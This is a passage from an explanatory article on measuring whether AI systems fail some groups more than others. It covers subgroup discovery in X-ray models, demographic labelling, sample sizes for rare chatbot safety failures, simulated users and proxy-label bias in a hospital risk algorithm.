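Such a search almost always flags some slices, even when the system works equally well for everyone. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are 760 slices defined by two traits. If the tester flags any result that chance alone would produce 5% of the time, about 38 slices will be flagged by chance. Testers therefore have to correct for the number of comparisons, and should check the worst slices on fresh records.

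Clustering can find groups even when the records contain no traits at all. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried it on a set of 223,228 chest X-rays. They first trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart. A second model, developed for everyday images, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering program then sorted the X-rays into 15 groups, using both this list, z, and the first model's prediction, ŷ. The probability that an X-ray belongs to group j is proportional to

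P(j) × P(z | j) × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

Here P(j) is the group's share of the X-rays, and γ controls how much weight the prediction gets. X-rays tend to be grouped together if they look alike and receive similar predictions. The researchers formed the groups using one set of X-rays and measured the model's errors on another.

Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups that the researchers had named in advance, such as women, Black patients and people over 60, and from 61% to 92% across groups that the program found. The difference was larger still for the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected, which ranged from 39% to 60% across the named groups and from 10% to 98% across the discovered ones.

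A discovered group is much more useful if its members have something recognisable in common. To check this, the researchers compared patient records and X-ray details inside each group with those outside it, and kept only differences that were statistically significant and reasonably large. Many groups shared a camera angle or visible medical equipment, while sex and race mattered less. To test the program on groups they already knew, the researchers also added a hospital tag, vertical lines, both or neither to the X-rays. The program separated all four kinds without any information about the marks.

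One group the program found contained an unusually large share of heavy men. The model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group, compared with 47% overall. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist. But the program used the model's own predictions to form the groups, which can produce a gap by itself. If it groups together X-rays that the model marked as showing no enlarged heart, the model will have missed nearly every enlarged heart in that group, whatever the patients have in common.

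In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model had the same problem in reverse. It marked almost everyone "yes", so it caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but also raised a false alarm for 98% of the patients without one. No recorded trait explained what the patients in this group had in common.

To find out whether the model fails heavy men, a tester would have to select them by sex and weight, without using the model's predictions, and measure again. The model caught 48% of enlarged hearts among all men and 47% among morbidly obese patients of both sexes, so any failure would have to be specific to the combination of being male and heavy, or to something else that the patients in the discovered group share.

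The model also did poorly on another group, which included many people with pacemakers. The researchers retrained it to do better on this group, and its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. But only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so the gain could be due to chance. Several other groups matched no recorded trait, so a doctor has to look through their images for a common feature and may not find one.

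### When nobody knows who belongs to the group

Even when a tester has named the right group, the data may not show who is in it. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that patients' race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States, and results or other information by age group for fewer than 19%. A participant in Madaio and colleagues' workshops doubted that their company had any approved method for collecting the data a fairness test would need.

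The most obvious way to find out who belongs to a group is to ask people. This works best for traits that others cannot see, such as many disabilities. But some people decline to answer, and they may differ from those who reply. Others may answer falsely, such as a child who enters a false date of birth to get an adult account.

Another method, common in American studies of lending and health care, estimates race from a person's surname and address. Census data show how people with a given surname describe their race, and what share of each racial group lives in a given neighbourhood. The method combines the two:

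P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose testers are estimating people's race from surname and neighbourhood, and there are only two groups. Among people with a certain surname, 60% are white and 40% are Black, and a Black person is six times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's share of people with the surname by its relative likelihood of living there gives 0.6 × 1 for white and 0.4 × 6 for Black, a ratio of 0.6 to 2.4. A person with that surname who lives there therefore has an estimated 80% probability of being Black. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group. It tends to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and it can't identify disabled people.

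Chatbot companies have started to estimate users' ages from their behaviour. A developer can train a classifier on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, and the classifier learns which patterns are more common among teenagers. OpenAI began introducing such a model for ChatGPT in January 2026. It uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day the user is active. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the settings for under-18s, and adults can verify their age to remove them.

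That caution makes sense for protecting teenagers, but it makes the predicted ages less useful for measuring how well a system treats them. Suppose a safety classifier misses 37% of teenagers in danger and 10% of adults in danger, as in the earlier example. The test contains 1,000 teenagers and 9,000 adults, all in danger. The age model labels 80% of the teenagers correctly but also labels 10% of the adults as teenagers.

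| | Labeled as teenagers | Labeled as adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real teenagers | 800 | 200 |
| Real adults | 900 | 8,100 |
| Teenagers the classifier misses | 296 | 74 |
| Adults the classifier misses | 90 | 810 |
| Measured miss rate | 22.7% | 10.7% |

The true gap is 27 percentage points, but the measured gap is only 12. More than half the people labeled as teenagers are adults, because there were so many more adults to mislabel. In general,

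measured gap = true gap × (a − b),

where a is the share of real teenagers among people labeled as teenagers, and b is their share among people labeled as adults. Here a is 47.1% and b is 2.4%, so the measured gap is 44.7% of the true one. A tester who knows the real ages of a smaller sample can estimate a and b and correct the result, though the correction also magnifies any random error.

The formula holds only if labeling mistakes are unrelated to the safety classifier's mistakes. For example, teenagers who write in heavy slang might be easy to recognise as teenagers, but the safety classifier might also misread them more often. The correctly labeled teenagers would then have a higher miss rate than teenagers as a whole. Mislabeling usually makes the measured gap smaller than the true one, but in this case it would shrink the gap less, and the measured gap could even exceed the true one.

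Testers also cannot predict age from behaviour they have not yet observed, so they cannot use this method to label the first users of a new product or the author of a single prompt in an offline evaluation.

### What privacy law allows

European law makes some of these labels hard to obtain. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies from processing data on racial or ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Data about disability usually count as health data. Age and sex are not on this list, so the rules for them are less strict. Guessing these traits from other data probably doesn't get around the ban, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait receives the same protection.

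The EU AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of "high-risk" systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

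This exception lets a company use sensitive data, but the company still has to obtain the data, and most general chatbots fall outside the high-risk categories it covers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, and replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". In negotiations in 2026, both the European Parliament and the member states favoured keeping the stricter wording.

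The United States has no general equivalent of the European ban, but some of its laws have a similar effect. Lenders may not ask applicants their race except in cases such as mortgages, which is one reason researchers estimate it from names and addresses. Children's privacy law requires an online service to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal data from a child under 13. A company can often avoid that duty if it aims its product at a general audience and doesn't know its users' ages, which gives it a reason not to find out how old they are.

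A developer can test for harm to specific groups without labeling every user. Privacy advocates have good grounds for caution about such labels, because a database of users' ethnicity or disabilities could leak, or the company could use it for advertising. The developer can instead pay volunteers who agree to describe themselves, as long as it recruits enough people from each group. For group-specific dangers, testers can also write the traits into the test, for example by having an adult play a 13-year-old in conversation with a chatbot. This uses no real child's data, but the result depends on how well the adult knows how 13-year-olds write.

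## How many test cases each group needs

Testers who have named a group and can identify its members still need enough test cases from it. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one in ten suicidal teenagers, there is a 12% chance that a test with 20 such teenagers will find no failures.

### What a clean result proves

If a system fails in a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how high p could be before a clean result becomes implausible, and statisticians usually draw that line at a chance of 5%:

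(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n.

If a system passes n test cases with no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its true failure rate, a result known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule when a report describes no complications in more than 30 patients. To claim a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs 300 cases with no failures, and to claim one below 0.1%, 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 475 cases for the 1% claim.

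The rule assumes that the tester drew the cases independently and at random from the situations the claim covers, so ten prompts reworded 30 times each do not count as 300 cases.

To make a claim about every group, a tester needs 300 clean cases from each. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, which require 12,000 cases. Adding one more yes-or-no trait, such as disability, doubles that. These totals assume that the tester can collect the same number of cases from each group. If the smallest group makes up 0.5% of users, a random sample would need about 60,000 people to include 300 from that group.

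In practice, the small groups often contain very few people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* uses a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and race had fewer than 25 patients. If a program made no mistakes on those six women, its error rate for patients like them could still be as high as 39%. This figure comes from the exact equation because the rule of three is too rough for so few cases. Testers tend to drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category.

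### What it costs to compare groups

A tester looking for unequal error has to measure a difference between two rates, which takes more cases than putting a limit on one rate. The number depends partly on power, the chance that the test will detect a gap that really exists. For a power of 80% and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

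cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, the tester needs about 2,300 cases per group. With only 300 per group, the test would miss this gap more than four times in five. Extra cases from the larger group help only a little. Even with an unlimited supply of them, the tester would still need about 1,500 from the smaller group.

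Making many comparisons produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, 40 comparisons produce about two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 87% if the comparisons are independent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons, this lowers the threshold to 0.125% and roughly doubles the number of test cases each group needs.

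| What the tester wants to do | Cases per group | Cases for 40 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show a failure rate below 1% (no failures seen) | 300 | 12,000 |
| Show a failure rate below 0.1% (no failures seen) | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| Tell 1% from 2% | 2,300 | 92,000 |
| Tell 1% from 2%, corrected for 40 comparisons | 4,900 | 196,000 |
| Tell 0.1% from 0.2% | 23,500 | 940,000 |

A tester who applies the correction without adding cases gets fewer false alarms but misses more real gaps. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports 21 tests of whether a language model's labels disagreed more often with the judgments of some demographic groups than others. On one dataset, the model disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23 to 30% of the time. After correction, none of the 21 results was significant, so the data can't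 show whether this gap is real or due to chance.

False alarms can also come from a badly chosen comparison, and correcting for the number of tests will not remove them. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) describes 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 subgroups, in which no combination of traits had any effect beyond the traits' separate effects. A method that considers one trait at a time still flagged an average of 66 subgroups per dataset as special cases. A method that compares each subgroup with the sum of its traits' separate effects flagged an average of 0.09. The 66 are false alarms only in the sense that combining the traits had no extra effect. A subgroup can still do badly because two ordinary disadvantages add up, and someone testing for harm would want to know that.

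### Rare crises in ordinary conversations

So far every case has been relevant to the question, but very few are in ordinary chatbot traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates of how common some sensitive situations are. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among messages, 0.05% contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these initial estimates may change materially.

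ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people a week, and 0.07% was 560,000. Yet a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five with signs of suicidal thoughts. Suppose the model gives a bad reply to 5% of such messages. The chance that the sample contains no failure at all is then

(1 − 0.0005 × 0.05)^10,000 ≈ 78%.

The developer would probably see no failures in testing. But if each of the 1.2 million people sent one such message, the model would fail 60,000 times a week.

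The 5% is an assumption, but probably not far off. It implies 2.5 failures per 100,000 messages. When Williams and colleagues ran automatic graders over real conversations with GPT-5.4, a ChatGPT model released in March 2026, they counted 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies.

At that rate, even very large samples contain few failures from any one subgroup. To detect that one group gets twice as many self-harm failures as another, a tester would need about 640,000 random messages from each. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 messages from all users combined. If teenagers had sent 5% of these, their 35,000 messages would have contained one or two self-harm failures. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model has the same limit. According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it can't be expected to measure behaviour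 that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Searching for the conversations that matter

To collect 300 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, a developer would have to go through about 600,000 random ones. That is too many for clinicians to read, so the developer runs a classifier over them and studies the messages it flags.

The classifier's recall is the share of relevant messages that it finds, and its precision is the share of flagged messages that are relevant. OpenAI says it has to tolerate false positives, which lower precision, to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier would perform at two settings on a million messages, of which 500 are relevant.

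| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant messages found | 450 | 300 |
| Other messages flagged | 9,995 (1%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 4% | 38% |
| Apparent prevalence, counting every flagged message | 1.04% | 0.08% |

At the loose setting, reviewers read 23 flagged messages for each relevant one. The strict setting saves them most of that work, but the classifier misses 200 relevant messages. These are probably the indirect ones, which a chatbot is also most likely to answer badly, so a test set built from the flagged messages would be too easy. Neither setting gives the true prevalence of 0.05% unless the developer corrects for both false positives and missed messages, so OpenAI has reason to warn that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot.

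Even a large random sample can contain few conversations with people at risk. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. Only six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash pointed the user to crisis resources in all six. The researchers, several of whom work for the company that makes Ash, used the rule of three to report that at most 0.5% of conversations contain a missed crisis. That is correct for all conversations, but six cases without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 39% among conversations in which someone was at risk.

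An automated judge searched all 20,000 conversations, and clinicians checked what the safety classifier had missed. This search found three conversations in which a user had mentioned self-harm and Ash gave no crisis resources. On the random 600, the judge had flagged 11 conversations, including all six relevant ones, for a precision of 55%. With only six to find, its true recall could be far below 100%. Some users are also very hard to detect. One had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the safety classifier did not flag later messages written only in that code.

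### Taking more cases from small groups, or harder ones

The most direct remedy is oversampling, which means taking more cases from a small group than its share of users would give. Suppose a test has 10,000 cases and the group makes up 1% of users. A random sample would include about 100 cases from the group. If the tester instead takes 3,000 from the group and 7,000 from everyone else, the estimate for the group becomes about five and a half times as precise. The tester can still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each group's result by its true share of users, though this estimate is about 18% less precise than with a random sample. The tradeoff is usually worthwhile, but the tester has to know who belongs to the group and find 3,000 of them, who may be expensive to recruit.

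A tester can oversample situations in the same way. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing future samples towards conversations in which the model is likely to misbehave, then correcting for the skew. The correction can make the estimate unstable. If the tester includes flagged conversations at 100 times the rate of unflagged ones, a failure in an unflagged conversation has to count 100 times as much as a failure in a flagged one. Two or three failures in unflagged conversations can then change the estimate substantially.

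Developers often skip the correction and collect only hard cases, so their results don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. OpenAI did this with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and notes that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

A test of hard cases can also mislead when it finds no failures. OpenAI's difficult prompts about extremism produced no failures in any of four successive models. Yet Williams and colleagues found that the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between the last two models. On prompts about non-violent crime, failures fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. The rule of three does not apply to such a test, however many prompts it contains, because the prompts are not a random sample of what users write.

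### Borrowing information from other groups

A statistical model can improve the estimate for a small group by using results from other groups. In its simplest form, the model pulls each group's measured rate Z towards the average A of all groups:

estimate = A + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (Z − A).

Here σ² is the variance of the random error in Z, which is large for small groups, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. Suppose the average failure rate is 10% and true rates typically differ from it by 5 points. A group with 4 failures in 20 cases has a measured rate of 20%, but the model's estimate is about 14%, because the excess could easily have occurred by chance in so few cases. For a group with the same measured rate from 100 failures in 500 cases, the estimate is about 19%.

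*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* describes a more refined version, which predicts a group's rate from its separate traits. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore uses data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The model also has a term for each combination of traits, but a penalty keeps this term near zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

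To test the method, the researchers treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the whole population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and compared the estimates with the true rates. For groups of 25 or fewer, pooled estimates were much closer to the true rates than separate ones. Their margins of error were up to 20% narrower and about as trustworthy. Because a margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, narrowing it by 20% would otherwise take roughly 50% more cases, or nine Hispanic women instead of the six in the data.

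Even with pooling, the margins of error for one important measure, the share of high-risk patients whom the program missed, were too wide for the researchers to tell whether the groups differed. They conclude that the sample was too small and warn against reading the result as evidence of equality.

Pooling pulls each group's estimate towards what is typical, so it understates how unusual an exceptional group is, and that is the group the tester most needs to find. In *Gender Shades*, Face++ had an error rate of 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Someone who knew only its error rates for lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned men, and assumed that the effects of sex and skin tone add up, would have predicted 5.9%. With enough darker-skinned women in the test, a pooled model's estimate would have moved close to the real rate, but with only five or ten it might not have.

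Such exceptions may be uncommon. *LLM GerryMandering* examined 13 open models and found that, on average, the results for 3% of subgroups differed from the sum of their traits' effects. But those tests used answers on a rating scale, and dangerous failures may follow a different pattern.

Pooling can also help when the cases come from an unrepresentative sample, such as the few users who rate a chatbot's replies. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) adapts an opinion-polling method that pools ratings across groups and then weights each group to match its share of real use. The paper groups feedback by topic, so its method might estimate how well a chatbot handles conversations about grief, but not how well it responds to teenagers.

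### Simulated users

Collecting test conversations takes a lot of work because someone has to play the user. Human role-play is slow and varies from person to person, according to *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026). Replaying the user's side of an old conversation doesn't work well either, because the recorded replies no longer make sense if the new system asks different questions. Many developers therefore have a language model play the user, which makes it practical to collect thousands of conversations, but the results are useful only if the simulated users behave like real ones.

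Simulated users have so far mostly been too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of an airline or an online shop in the same 165 tasks. The customer-service agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to give every detail at once, while people left things out and complained when the agent made a mistake.

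*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found much the same when comparing seven simulators with 1,000 real chatbot conversations, some of them about health. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102, and generally revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. The seventh, trained on real users' messages, averaged only 90. A person in crisis may write in fragments or conceal the problem, so a simulator that explains everything would probably make a chatbot look safer than it is.

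The error is larger for some groups than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do online shopping tasks with an agent. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 people. The researchers also compared success with real and simulated users at each level of difficulty. The average discrepancy was larger for the group the agent served worse, at 20.3 percentage points for the Black speakers and 11.7 for the white speakers.

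The choice of simulator also affects the results. On the full set of shopping tasks, changing the language model that played the user raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A tester who used different simulators for different groups could mistake the resulting difference for a gap between the groups.

Simulated suicidal users may not match the profiles they are meant to follow. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) examined an automated safety test developed at Spring Health, the mental health company where they work. Clinicians wrote ten profiles of users with different levels of suicide risk and openness about it, and language models played these users in 90 conversations with chatbots. Other clinicians then rated each simulated user's suicide risk and openness. Their risk rating matched the profile 72% of the time, and when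 it didn't, it was nearly always lower. Their openness rating matched only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from guessing among the three levels. Users who disclose little are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise as at risk, and a tester who asks for such users can't be confident of getting them.

Cheap conversations also tempt testers to overcount. Conversations based on the same profile tend to go the same way, so they are not independent. If each profile produces m conversations and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n conversations carry as much information as

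n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten profiles and a correlation of 0.5 (an assumed value), 90 conversations are worth 18. Running 3,000 conversations from the same ten profiles raises this only to 20. A clean result would then allow a failure rate of about 14%, not the 0.1% that the rule of three gives for 3,000 independent cases. To learn more, the tester needs more profiles, and someone who knows the group has to write them.

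The language models in these studies are no longer the best available. Newer ones may imitate people better, but Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic users. When they instructed one model to avoid the faults they had found, some of its behaviour became more human but its overall realism score fell. They recommend running most comparisons with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. The human testers have to include enough people from each group that matters. If Seshadri and colleagues had recruited only speakers of Standard American English, they would not have found the much larger error for the other group.

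## When the test measures the wrong thing

A tester can name the right groups, collect thousands of cases from each and still get a misleading result if the answers used for scoring are skewed. Many tests score a system against a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the system is meant to predict. For example, a tester might score a program that detects low blood oxygen against readings from pulse oximeters, finger clips that tend to overestimate oxygen in dark-skinned patients. The program could match those readings equally well for every group and still miss low oxygen more often in dark-skinned patients.

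### Spending in place of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital.

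The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to produce a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% for extra help, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%. The hospital treated the score as a measure of who needed care, but the developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost the following year.

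Judged by cost, the software passed a test by group. Scores are calibrated across groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. For a score R and a cost C, that means

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white],

where E stands for the average. This was roughly true at every level of risk. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and white patients $34,059.

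The researchers then measured health instead of cost. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

Both results can be true because average spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers described in earlier research, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranks a Black patient below an equally sick white patient, and making the forecast more accurate would not help.

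### Who would qualify under another label

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected automatically. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%. That figure, the study's best known, comes from swapping patients according to illnesses they turned out to have, which no software can know in advance.

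The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label the model predicts | Black patients among the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic illnesses |
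| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the program. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money. But the program saves money mostly by preventing emergencies, and the illness model predicted avoidable costs almost as well as the model trained on total costs.

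Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### How outsiders found it, and what has happened since

Such software is usually proprietary, and outsiders rarely see more than its output. But Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the claims data that went into them, the quantity the software predicted, and medical records showing how sick the patients became. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result, so it already held data that could have revealed the problem.

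The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Under the original label, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The new label cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a future version, but the study ends before any release.

The problem extended beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) reported that the society, eight leading health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the findings. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential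 Solutions to Address Bias* (2023). A review limited to algorithms that use race as an input would have missed this one.

Four years after the original study, tools for choosing these patients were still often designed to predict future spending, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024). Checking a label for bias does not always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing possible labels and picking the one with the least racial bias, and applies it to the same three labels using only 1,024 patient records. But those records must include a better label than cost, and a developer that holds only billing data may not have one.

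### Why the best predictor can score differently for each group

Scores can be hard to interpret even when the label is sound. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if the label is correct, the data are representative and the model predicts as well as its inputs allow, its performance will generally differ between groups because the groups themselves differ.

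Suppose a program has to predict whether patients have a lung infection based only on whether they have a cough. In every group, 70% of people with a cough are infected, and so are 5% of people without one. The program is most accurate if it answers "yes" for everyone with a cough and "no" for everyone else. Its answers will then be correct for 70% of the people with a cough and 95% of the others. Suppose also that coughs are three times as common in a smaller group as in a larger one, perhaps because people in the smaller group live near a busy road.

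| | Larger group | Smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with a cough | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 22% | 5% |

All three measures differ between the groups, even though the program treats every cough alike and no program with the same information could be more accurate for either group. A program can therefore have unequal scores and still serve each group as well as it can.

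Equal results across groups are not sufficient either. The developer could bring both groups to 80% by giving wrong answers to some people in the larger group, which would help nobody. At each score, the hospital software's results for cost were nearly equal across groups, but it still ranked sick Black patients too low.

This does not excuse every gap. The 80% is a limit on what this program can do with a cough, but a developer can choose to collect better information. A chest X-ray, for example, might raise accuracy for people with a cough and would help the smaller group most.

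### Comparing like with like

To find out how much of a gap comes from differences between the groups, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. The tester picks a variable V that might explain the gap, here the cough, and gives each person a weight so that V is as common in the whole population as it is in group g. The remaining gap is

T_g = (accuracy in group g) − (accuracy for everyone, reweighted to match g).

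Suppose the larger group has 9,000 people and the smaller one 1,000. Overall, 24% of people have a cough, compared with 60% of the smaller group. Each person with a cough therefore gets a weight of 60/24 = 2.5, and each person without one gets 40/76 ≈ 0.53. The table applies these weights to the program above and to two worse ones.

| | Best program | Right about only 60% of coughs in the smaller group | Right about only 60% of coughs in both groups |
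| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, larger group | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy, smaller group | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy for everyone, reweighted | 80% | 78.5% | 74% |
| Remaining gap | 0 | −4.5 points | 0 |

For the best program, the difference in coughs explains the whole gap. A gap of 4.5 points remains in the middle column, so something else is wrong. The program may handle the smaller group's coughs badly, or a cough may be a less reliable sign of infection in that group. The tester would have to investigate further.

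The last column shows a weakness of the adjusted comparison, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. This program is needlessly bad at judging coughs, which harms the smaller group more because coughs are more common in it. But the gap after adjustment is zero, since the program is equally bad with everyone's coughs. A developer who published only the adjusted figure would make the program look harmless. The researchers recommend reporting the adjusted comparison alongside the ordinary one.

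The choice of V also depends on why the groups differ. Adjusting for symptoms makes sense if the same symptoms mean the same risk in every group. If an illness is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it, the tester should instead compare the groups' false negative rates among sick people and false positive rates among healthy people. In the cough example, that comparison would make the best program wrongly appear to treat the groups differently. The tester often cannot tell from the data alone which situation applies, so the choice rests partly on knowledge of the illness.

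Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californian census records. When a model predicted who earned more than $50,000, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the variation in its performance between racial and ethnic groups. When it predicted who had public health insurance, those differences generally did not explain the variation, and telling the model each person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group.

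### When some people are missing from the data

All of this assumes the test data represent the people the system will be used on. If the way people get into the data makes them unrepresentative, the data have selection bias, which can make comparisons between groups invalid.

In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of people without the predicted outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. At those rates, if each group has 1,000 people and 200 of them are sick, the records will contain 100 sick and 640 healthy people from the first group, and 50 sick and 640 healthy from the second. The true rate of illness is 20% in both groups, but the recorded rate is 13.5% in the first and 7.2% in the second.

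A program trained on these records would underestimate the risk for everyone, and would rate the second group at about half the risk of the first. Its forecasts would appear accurate for both groups when tested on the same records. Reweighting the records would not reveal the error, because the missing people are not in them. To detect it, the tester needs evidence from another source, such as a household survey, that sick people in the second group are less likely to see a doctor.

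Selection does less damage when it depends only on something the program takes into account. If a clinic's records include too few young people, a good program that uses age can still forecast correctly for a patient of a given age, although its average accuracy may change in a younger population.

### The same question from different people

Tests of language models also have a population, which is the people whose questions they contain. Medical benchmarks often consist of exam cases written by clinicians, and every model gets the same wording. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a model can answer questions worded the way a doctor would word them. Splitting the cases by the patient's sex or race doesn't show how the model would respond to those patients' own wording, because clinicians wrote all the cases.

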